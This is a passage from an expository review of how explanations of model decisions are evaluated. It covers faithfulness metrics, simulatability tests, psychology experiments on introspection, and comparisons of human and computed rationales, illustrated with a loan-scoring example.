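Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when we remove the cited words, and sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence drops to 35% without the cited words and to 85% with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both results are good, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

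The formulas apply to both words that a program highlights and words that a person marks. But deleting almost any words can change a model's output, so a score means little on its own. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also deleted words in a random order. On film reviews, this lowered the model's confidence by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.187 for deleting words that LIME ranked as important.

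The two measures correspond to different claims. If we replace the applicant's short residence with the average for people who just passed, the total is 195, which is still a fail. If we keep the short residence and replace everything else with those averages, the total is 20 + 55 + 52 + 58 = 185, also a fail. An officer who said "it was your length of residence" would therefore be right if they meant that the short residence was enough to fail an otherwise typical successful applicant, but wrong if they meant that this applicant would have passed with an average length of residence.

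The result also depends on the replacement value. If we had removed length of residence by setting it to zero points, the total would have fallen from 170 to 150, and the main reason for the refusal would have appeared to help the applicant.

Deleting words avoids choosing a replacement, but it can leave the model with input unlike its training text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a film review in which the marked words were "the greatest family-oriented". The model was more confident that the review was positive when it received only these words than when it received the whole text, so sufficiency was negative. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding words on the model, and warn that incomplete, ungrammatical inputs can make models behave irregularly. A person's marked words may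 therefore score poorly because the person misjudged what the model relied on or because the model handled the fragment badly.

### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four inputs, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three feature attributions, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity checks whether the numbers in an attribution predict the changes in the score. In this example it is

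infidelity = average of (φⱼ − dⱼ)²

where φⱼ is the number that the attribution gives to input j, and dⱼ is the actual fall in the score when that input is switched off. For the other two measures, the cited inputs are the two with the highest numbers.

| Attribution to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
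| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The top attribution perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single input but ranks last on the other two measures. This can happen because the inputs interact. The score is 1 when only the first and second inputs are on, and 7 when only the second and third are on.

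Shanklin and colleagues designed the example to prove that such reversals can happen, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice. They argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims, and that the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. An applicant looking for errors in a credit report, for example, needs to know which corrections would make the most difference.

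Once a tester has decided what an explanation claims, which changes to try and how to combine the results, the model's behaviour determines whether the claim is true. But a software company could report only the measure on which its product does best, so "our explanations are 95% faithful" means little unless the company also says what it measured.

### Predicting the model's outputs

Simulatability tests check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which the predictor sees an input, the model's answer to it and an altered input, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor then receives an explanation of the original answer and guesses again. If the second guesses are more accurate than the first, the explanations were useful.

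Someone who had seen the scorecard's shortfalls could work out that the applicant would still fail with 45 points for residence, but a person told only "your income was too low" might wrongly expect a large pay rise to lead to approval.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

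If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% of the time with one, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled people.

The test must compare predictions made with the explanation to those of a subject expert who has seen neither the model nor any explanation of it. A lending expert who has never seen the bank's model can still guess that an applicant with several missed payments will get a low score. If we gave this expert an explanation and counted only the correct predictions afterwards, we would credit the explanation with what the expert already knew. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to be sure people are using the explanation and not their knowledge of the world.

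In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In the control condition, the language models received only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They still predicted correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the right answer to the task would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the language models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually made only a small difference.

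Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, since knowing the subject is least likely to be enough in those cases. A bank could similarly choose files on which its lending experts and its model disagree.

An explanation can also do well by revealing what the answer labels mean. Researchers sometimes replace the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 0" to stop predictors from solving the task themselves. When Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon", it beat every real explanation they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

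A second control tests whether an explanation has to come from the model it explains. Mayne and colleagues first measured how much language models' self-explanations helped predictors. They then replaced each one with an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations produced normalised gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the model family, and the replacements produced 28% to 33%. The self-explanations were consistently better, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

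A reviewer who knows a model's output but not how the model works may still give sensible reasons that help people predict its decisions, because the reviewer and the model often agree. The reasons show that the reviewer knows something about the model itself only if they help more than the reasons of an equally experienced person who was told only the output.

A model's explanations of its own decisions must pass the same tests as any other account. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from models trained to explain themselves made strong predictors less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

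### Checking a reason without the model

Most of these tests require running the model again, which applicants usually can't do. They may be able to check a reason against public records instead, but this can make a false account of the model look well supported.

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, demonstrated this with records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend. They wrote a program to defend labelling people high-risk or low-risk. It searched 4,937 past cases for groups of people who shared one or two characteristics, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, and whose reoffending rate was significantly above or below the average. The program could then justify a high-risk label by placing the person in a group with a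 high rate, or a low-risk label by placing them in a group with a low rate. Zhou and Joachims did not allow it to mention race, sex or age.

Anyone with the records could verify each justification. But the program only had to find one group that supported the decision. Most defendants belonged to many groups, and when a program tries so many combinations, some will pass a test of statistical significance by chance. In 846 of 1,235 new cases (68.5%), the program could find a verifiable justification for either label.

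Zhou and Joachims then created a deliberately racist model, which assigned labels to defendants according to their race. The program could produce a defence for 88% of this model's decisions, compared with 91% of decisions based on COMPAS and 83% of random decisions. They had reported the basic result at a workshop in 2022.

The justifications were checkable claims about who reoffends, but none correctly explained why the racist model had labelled anyone high-risk. Anyone able to run that model could have found this out by changing a defendant's convictions and then the recorded race, because only changing the race would have affected the label.

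Comparing many cases helps when the model is not accessible. If a justification for one person's high-risk label applies equally well to people with low-risk labels, something may be wrong. Zhou and Joachims measured how often people to whom a justification could apply had received the same label. They call this sufficiency, but it is unrelated to DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name. For justifications using up to three characteristics, the average was 62% for the racist model and 67% for COMPAS. No obvious threshold separates the two, because a simple justification offered in good faith will also have exceptions.

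The difference became clear only when Zhou and Joachims allowed the program to mention race. The racist model's figure rose to 92%, while COMPAS's rose only to 69%. An auditor could use the same method, but would already have to suspect race and have the records and decisions for many people. With that information, the auditor could test for discrimination without looking at the official justifications.

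## Experiments on whether people know why a decision was made

Psychologists can test people's explanations of their own decisions much as an auditor tests explanations of a model's decisions. They change something about the situation, see whether people decide differently, and compare the result with the reasons people give.

### People's own decisions

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

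People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it made very similar predictions about the effect it would have had.

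Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly influence a decision of that kind, rather than remembering how they decided. This often gives the right answer, as when someone says they dislike a stranger for hitting them. It fails when the real influence seems implausible, or when a plausible one made no difference. A loan officer who attributes a model's low score to the applicant's low income is making the same kind of judgement about the model.

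Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. The studies also don't always show which individuals were wrong. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them the reason they gave may have been the real one.

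Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

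The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified afterwards. Even when the faces were dissimilar and participants had unlimited time to choose, they noticed at most 27% of the swaps at the time.

Some participants then justified the choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been their reason for the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others mentioned a feature that only the original face had, such as a smile, so they had kept some memory of what they chose. Raters who didn't know which choices were genuine found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons given for genuine and swapped choices. A confident, detailed reason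 is therefore poor evidence that the speaker remembers deciding that way. But the similarity doesn't prove that people's reasons for their genuine choices were also false.

The effect also appears without the card trick. In three earlier computer versions, each with about 20 people, participants noticed 19% to 37% of the swaps. When the researchers later switched the tastes and smells of consumer products, people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous but had not led to a continuing programme of experiments.

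Little depended on these choices, and participants had no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. A loan officer who spent an hour on a file might well notice if someone changed an approval to a refusal, but one who spent a minute on it and was asked for reasons a month later might simply explain whatever decision was in the file.

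### When people can report their reasons

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can give reliable reports under the right conditions. On this account, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, and can report some of it later if they still remember it. But if a question is about something they never attended to, as when a shopper never thought about the position of the stockings, they have nothing to remember and can only infer an answer.

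Ericsson and Simon cite experiments in which people sorted cards and stated their reasons or rules as they went along. In one, the reasons matched where people put the cards on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people said where a card should go before placing it, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Because they spoke first, these participants couldn't have invented the rule to fit a choice they had already made. But sorting cards by a simple rule is much easier to describe than weighing a loan application.

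Ericsson and Simon also object to the questions in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. In one study, an experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. Participants could remember their own thoughts but not how they compared with people they had never met, so the question encouraged speculation.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Ericsson and Simon say that most of the questions came too late for people to answer from short-term memory, while Nisbett and Wilson say that almost all came immediately, often within seconds. Delay can't explain the stocking result, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice. But both sides accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate conclusions they have reached. Neither would expect shoppers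 to report an influence they never noticed.

Notes that an officer dictates while reading a file are therefore better evidence of the officer's reasoning than a letter written weeks later. Specific notes are also better evidence than general ones. Ericsson and Simon point out that someone could easily claim to have used subgoals to solve a problem without remembering any, but would find it harder to invent particular subgoals that fitted the rest of the evidence. Similarly, "I considered affordability" is weaker evidence than a calculation of how much the applicant would have left to live on after the repayments.

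Even good notes are incomplete. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker as observing that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. They also warn that people can report less about a task once practice has made it automatic. An officer with years of experience may therefore make good decisions but struggle to explain how.

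### Other people's decisions

Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that compared people's accounts of their own judgements with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect such ratings.

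The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers did just as well, and their answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, participants and observers made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same general beliefs. They propose crediting people with insight into their own judgements only if they describe those judgements more accurately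 than an observer can. Simulatability tests need the same kind of control.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact, and averages can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning. The close match with observers shows that participants could have given those answers without special insight, but it does not show that they lacked such insight.

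Professionals do somewhat better. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares. Researchers estimated from the judgements how much weight each person had given to each factor, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The two differed seriously, but almost all the studies found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were remembering rules from their training. They suggested asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker at the next desk used. If the answer predicted the first stockbroker's own judgements as well as that stockbroker's report of their own weights did, there would be no reason to credit introspection.

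An applicant may not care whether an officer's explanation comes from introspection or from the training manual, as long as it is true. If the whole office follows the manual, an officer can explain a colleague's refusal by citing the rule that applied. Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports of their reasons to be most accurate where they share clear rules and get regular feedback on whether they are following them, and give university admissions officials as an example. The manual is much less helpful when the colleague departs from it, or when the output comes from a model that learned its weights from data.

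### A model that people can see inside

Even when people can see exactly how a model works, they must choose what to mention. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by links, with probabilities that determine how evidence about one variable affects the others. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that it rained last night and, independently, a 10% chance that the sprinkler was on. Either would make the grass wet, and nothing else would. The chance of wet grass is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, so if the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler was on rises to 0.10/0.28, or about 36%.

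We then see that our neighbour's grass is wet too. The neighbour has no sprinkler, so it must have rained. Rain is enough to explain our wet grass, so the probability that our sprinkler was on falls back to 10%.

Someone could explain this by saying "the sprinkler was probably off, because the neighbour's grass is wet". That explanation includes the right evidence but leaves out the rain, without which the inference makes no sense. An explanation can safely leave out the neighbour's grass if we already know that it rained and that our grass is wet, because the neighbour's grass then adds no information about the sprinkler.

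Tešić and Hahn, in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, asked human experts to explain inferences in a Bayesian network about wet grass. The experts' explanations revealed limitations in the programs that generate such explanations automatically. In *Explanation and argument* (2020), the thesis that contains the full study, Tešić notes that many methods only pick out the variables that best account for the evidence. He compares this to a prosecutor who names the killer without showing how the evidence supports the charge.

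One program that Tešić describes traces the paths from the evidence to the conclusion and identifies which evidence had the most impact, which had no impact given the rest, and which counted against the conclusion. A reviewer explaining a transparent credit model could use the same checklist. The explanation "You have too much debt" may name the most important factor but omit a long record of punctual payments that raised the score.

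The experts' explanations are useful as examples for programs to imitate, but a case study of this kind can't show how well a bank's own staff would do. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, note that people have trouble understanding Bayesian networks even though researchers regard them as transparent. A bank that adopts a model considered transparent may therefore still have to train its reviewers to interpret it.

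### Predicting an opaque model

Researchers can test what people have learned about a model they can't see inside by asking them to predict its outputs. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* with 46 people who had experience of machine learning or data science. The model was a neural network that used five facts about homes in Boston to classify them as low, medium or high price. Twenty-four participants saw explanations from LIME, and the other 22 saw explanations from SHAP.

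In a trial run, people interpreted the explanations according to what they already believed about things like crime rates, rather than what LIME or SHAP showed. Jalali and colleagues therefore renamed the five facts F1 to F5. This made the experiment a better test of the explanations but less like a reviewer's work, because a loan officer who sees the words "missed payments" already has an opinion about them.

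Participants studied three explained examples and then predicted the model's output for two homes it had misclassified. They were right in 35 of 92 attempts (38%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three classes. People using SHAP often worked out a home's true price class but failed to predict the model's mistake. A reviewer who knows the subject well could easily do the same, by predicting the correct output instead of the model's actual one.

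Participants then saw more explained examples, including some of the model's mistakes and some cases close to the boundary between classes. This time they were right in 54 of 92 attempts (59%). But they were making predictions about the same two homes as before, so practice may account for some of the improvement. No group worked without explanations, so it is also hard to know how much LIME and SHAP contributed.

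People's sense of how well they understood was unreliable. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two earlier tasks had been harder. Fifteen said the first, some because they had got used to the charts by the second, but none of the 15 had answered the second task's questions correctly. More experienced participants did better with SHAP, but less experienced ones did better with LIME, apparently because they spent longer on the questions.

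More recent experiments often use language models as the predictors because, as Poché and colleagues explain, studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim, so the explanation is misleading if the model says they don't. When researchers extended this test to longer writing, explanations helped more on tasks that required skill than on those that required knowledge.

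*Would this change your answer?* examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Before any special training, the models' explanations did not help any of the five language models used as predictors. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found more benefit because they studied classification of tabular data, which is closer to credit scoring. But a language model may use an explanation differently from a loan officer, so the benefit to people found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* is more relevant to human reviewers.

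### Can a reviewer learn a model?

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is about how well people know their own minds. A reviewer studying a model isn't introspecting, so poor introspection doesn't show that reviewers can't learn how a model behaves. But in both tasks, people are tempted to answer from general beliefs about what ought to matter. Jalali and colleagues saw this in their trial run, even though participants had explanations of the model in front of them.

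A reviewer also has a better chance of finding out that a belief about a decision is wrong than people have when they explain their own behavior. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames stress. The insomniac can always find some stress to blame, and can attribute sleeping well during a very stressful week to exhaustion. A loan officer who thinks income affects the score can check by rerunning the model with a different income.

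Loan officers would learn most from files where they disagree with the model. This has some support from Jalali and colleagues, who found that people improved after seeing the model's mistakes. But their participants spent only about an hour on the study, whereas an officer may work with the same model for years. In that time, an officer who regularly checks predictions could learn a great deal about the model, while one who only reads scores and supplies reasons for them could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

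## Experiments that set human and computed explanations side by side

To compare a loan officer's explanations with a program's, a researcher could ask the officer to mark the lines of a credit file that justify refusing the loan, then see whether SHAP picks out the same ones. Many experiments do something similar with film reviews, news articles or photographs. Researchers call the marked words or image regions human rationales. The people who provide them usually know nothing about the model and look at the same text or picture to explain why an answer is right.

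Once researchers have collected human and computed explanations, their next step determines what the experiment can show. They may measure how far the two overlap, delete the words an explanation cites to see whether the model's output changes, ask people which explanations they find helpful, or test whether an explanation helps people do a task.

### How people explain their own answers

When people explain an answer to someone else, they are often trying to persuade. In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained 60 people to use satellite photographs to judge how badly a disaster had damaged a building. Each participant then assessed ten pairs of before-and-after photographs, marked the evidence and wrote an explanation, without seeing a model. The researchers told them the goal was to "convince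 the other participants that your judgment of damage is correct".

Most participants compared the two photographs, perhaps because the screen showed them side by side. They also gave causal explanations, for example that a building must have been damaged because floodwater surrounded it. A saliency map can highlight the water, but it can't show why the water implies damage. Other participants estimated how much of the building was missing, or counted the damaged buildings nearby. *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (2021), an earlier paper on the same task, also reports that participants sometimes said how confident they were and explained their doubts.

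Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Strategies for Image Classification in Humans vs. Current Explainable AI*, found that people explored a picture more widely when they had to explain its category than when they only had to classify it. A human rationale may therefore be unfaithful even to the person's own decision, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest.

### People, programs and ChatGPT on the same task

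*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) collected explanations from people and then tested them against computed ones. Forty people read short passages, answered questions about them, and explained why their answers were correct. For each answer, they either highlighted words in the passage or wrote an explanation. This produced 156 explanations, 74 highlighted and 82 written.

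Most of the 82 written explanations explained very little. Sixty copied or paraphrased the passage, often adding where in it to look. Only six clarified something or said why a tempting alternative was wrong. Nine defended a wrong answer, and seven were irrelevant or incomplete. Copying may have been sensible, since the passage contained the answer to every question.

The computed explanations came from three sources. Two were methods for finding which words most influenced BERT, the language model that answered the questions. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves gradually towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the network's layers, dividing up credit for the output until it reaches the words. The third source was ChatGPT, which received the passage,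 the question, the answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. Like the 40 people, ChatGPT had to defend an answer, and it had no more information than they did about how BERT worked.

The words people highlighted had little overlap with the ones the two methods picked out, between 16% and 24% on a measure that counted only the words people had highlighted. People highlighted about 15 words on average, whereas the computed maps spread their scores over the whole passage. Pafla and colleagues therefore kept only the 15 highest-scoring words in each computed map, hoping to make the maps look more human. Participants in the next stage saw these shortened versions.

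In that stage, 136 other people each judged whether eight answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong, though participants didn't know the proportion. The researchers told participants that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, including those people had provided, so that nobody would favour an explanation because a human had written it. Every explanation supported the answer it came with, whether or not the answer was right.

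Highlights and written explanations went with different sets of questions, so only comparisons within each set are fair.

| Questions | Explanation shown | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First set | Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| First set | None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| First set | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| First set | Human highlights | 92 of 128 (72%) |
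| First set | Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (72%) |
| Second set | Human explanations | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Second set | None | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Second set | ChatGPT explanations | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Second set | Supporting sentences from the passage | 81 of 120 (68%) |

No difference within a set was statistically significant. With about 15 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it gave no sign that any kind of explanation helped people much.

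Participants nevertheless rated human highlights more helpful than either computed map. The gap with integrated gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and participants also took longer to reach a judgement with that method. But they found simply highlighting the answer in the passage about as helpful as the human highlights, so they may have valued the human highlights mainly for showing them where to look. Trust in the AI and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the kinds of highlight. Among the written explanations, participants trusted sentences from the passage more than ChatGPT's explanations, which were wordier.

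Human explanations of wrong answers came from people who had got the question wrong, and their answers could differ from BERT's. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore be due to the answers rather than the explanations.

### Why a helpful account of a wrong answer does harm

Participants' accuracy depended far more on whether the answer was right than on how it was explained. They accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) but spotted only 283 of 544 wrong ones (52%). In about nine in ten of their mistakes, they accepted a wrong answer.

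One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the right answer was the title Khagan, which appears earlier in the same sentence of the passage. One of the computed maps highlighted the words "posthumously declared", among others. The passage does mention that declaration, so a reader who checks whether the highlighted words support BERT's answer will find that they do, and may accept it.

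A helpful explanation lets the reader stop searching early. That is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the explanation has directed the reader to the evidence for it and away from the evidence against it. A confusing saliency map might do less harm because the reader has to read the whole passage. Pafla and colleagues suggest this as a reason people did well with integrated gradients despite finding it unhelpful, though the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

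Participants who trusted the AI more also made less accurate judgements (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26) or more satisfying (−0.25). These figures don't establish that trust caused the mistakes. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction at the end, when those who had noticed several wrong answers had reason to give low ratings. Suspicious participants also had an advantage because half the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 95% if 95% of the answers had been right.

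Other experiments suggest that explanations make people too ready to agree. Pafla and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's answers more often when the answers came with explanations, even if the answers were wrong. Pafla and colleagues also suspect that people judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves, and admit they did this while preparing their own experiment. A reviewer who does this would dismiss a faithful map showing that the model had relied on something strange, although that is when a map is most useful.

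Morrison and colleagues took explanations from their first group and showed them to new participants as if an AI had produced them. Causal explanations improved people's accuracy and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately when it was wrong. This may be because causal explanations give people more to check. For example, if an explanation blames a flood, they can look for water in the photograph. However, when the AI assessed the damage correctly but pointed to the wrong place, causal explanations could lead people to invent a reason why that place made sense.

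Incorrect explanations can do harm that outlasts the decision. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, they led participants to adopt flawed ways of reasoning about the task and made people and AI perform worse together. A loan officer who keeps reading, wrongly, that low income reduced the score may come to believe that the model uses income, and may still tell applicants this long after the bank has replaced the software.

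### Image regions chosen by people and by programs

Researchers can also compare explanations by showing people only the parts of the input that each explanation selects and testing whether they can still do the task. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and left only 5% of each visible.

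They chose that 5% in four ways. Two used data from an earlier study in which 25 people classified the full photographs themselves, rather than explaining a neural network's classifications. An eye tracker recorded where these people looked, and they outlined the area they considered most relevant. The other two ways used Grad-CAM and XRAI, which estimate the areas that most influenced a network's classification.

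New participants saw a word such as "desert", then the visible part of a photograph, and had to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, people could often rule out a match at a glance, since a piece of an office looks nothing like a desert. A second experiment, with 24 more people, therefore used only mismatches between similar categories, such as deserts and wheat fields. These are the percentages of wrong responses in the second experiment.

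| Source of the visible area | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 14.4 |

People made fewer errors overall with areas that other people had chosen, but the size of the advantage depended on the method and the picture. Grad-CAM was as good as the human choices for indoor scenes, where it tended to select the dishes on a dining table. It did badly on objects because it often showed the bottom of a lighthouse but not the top. XRAI did much better on objects than on indoor scenes, where it tended to select areas with clear edges, such as a window or the seat of a chair. When 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment depicted its category, their ratings followed much the same pattern.

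A fragment that people can't recognise may still be a faithful explanation. If the network identifies lighthouses by their bases, a map that shows the base is correct. Müller and colleagues point out that when human and computed maps differ, the network may be using unsuitable areas, the method may misidentify the areas the network used, or people may be mistaken about which areas matter.

They also ran the fragments through the network. The network and the human participants tended to do well on the same computed fragments, but their results diverged on the areas that people had chosen. However, Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which maps based on human eye movements were more faithful to a network than maps from four computed methods, even though the people whose eyes were tracked were not trying to explain the network.

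### Human rationales as a standard

Researchers often score computed explanations against human rationales, which they treat as correct. This measures plausibility, because the people who wrote the rationales were usually justifying an answer and had no evidence about the model.

Suppose a lending expert marks two missed payments as the reason to refuse a loan, but the bank's model gave a low score because of recent inquiries. Scoring explanations by their agreement with the expert would give full marks to a false explanation that cites the missed payments and none to a correct one that cites the inquiries.

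In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested agreement and faithfulness separately. They used rationales from people who had judged whether film reviews were positive, whether news articles contained signs of forced labour, and whether Wikipedia extracts supported claims about climate change. These annotators, who ranged from online workers to people with linguistic training, saw nothing from the models. Four language models did the same tasks and, when they got the answer right, listed the words that supported it.

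The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between people and models was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, between 0.12 and 0.48 for forced labour, and no higher than 0.24 for climate claims. But the three people who annotated the climate extracts averaged only 0.36 with each other, so the low climate scores partly reflect disagreement among people.

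Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness on the film reviews and news articles by masking the cited words a few at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. Masking the words people chose often had a strong effect, even though they chose them without seeing the model. Masking the words the models cited generally had at least as strong an effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation was less successful at finding the few most important words. It often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, and to the names of news agencies.

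This is evidence that a human rationale can identify words a model relies on, but the test favored both people and self-explanations. The researchers masked the words from these two sources in the order they found would affect the model most, but used relevance propagation's own ranking for its words. Masking the models' chosen words in random order had a weaker effect. The researchers also tested only correct answers. The words that make a review positive will probably matter to any person or model that classifies it correctly. A rationale for the correct answer is much less likely to explain a mistake, and a loan applicant most needs an explanation when the output is wrong.

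Brandl and Eberle cite earlier work in which people did not necessarily prefer human-written explanations to those from a language model.

Human rationales are harder still to use as a standard when people disagree. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 20,000 English posts, with three annotators each, and 7,000 Portuguese comments, with two experts each. The annotators had labelled the texts for hate speech or offensive language and marked the words that supported their labels, without seeing the models. The overlap between the words they marked was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese, where 1 means they marked exactly the same words. For one English post, two annotators chose "hate speech", while the third chose "offensive" and was the only one to mark the word "idiot".

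Researchers can combine annotators' rationales into a single standard by keeping the words that most annotators marked, keeping every word that anyone marked, or weighting each word by how many people marked it. Muscato and colleagues trained versions of a classifier on rationales combined in different ways and used its attention weights as explanations. On the Portuguese comments, the versions were almost equally accurate, at 90% to 91%, but their scores for overlap with human rationales ranged from 0.105 to 0.716. Some of this variation came from differences in training method, but a single figure for agreement with "the" human rationale still leaves out a lot.

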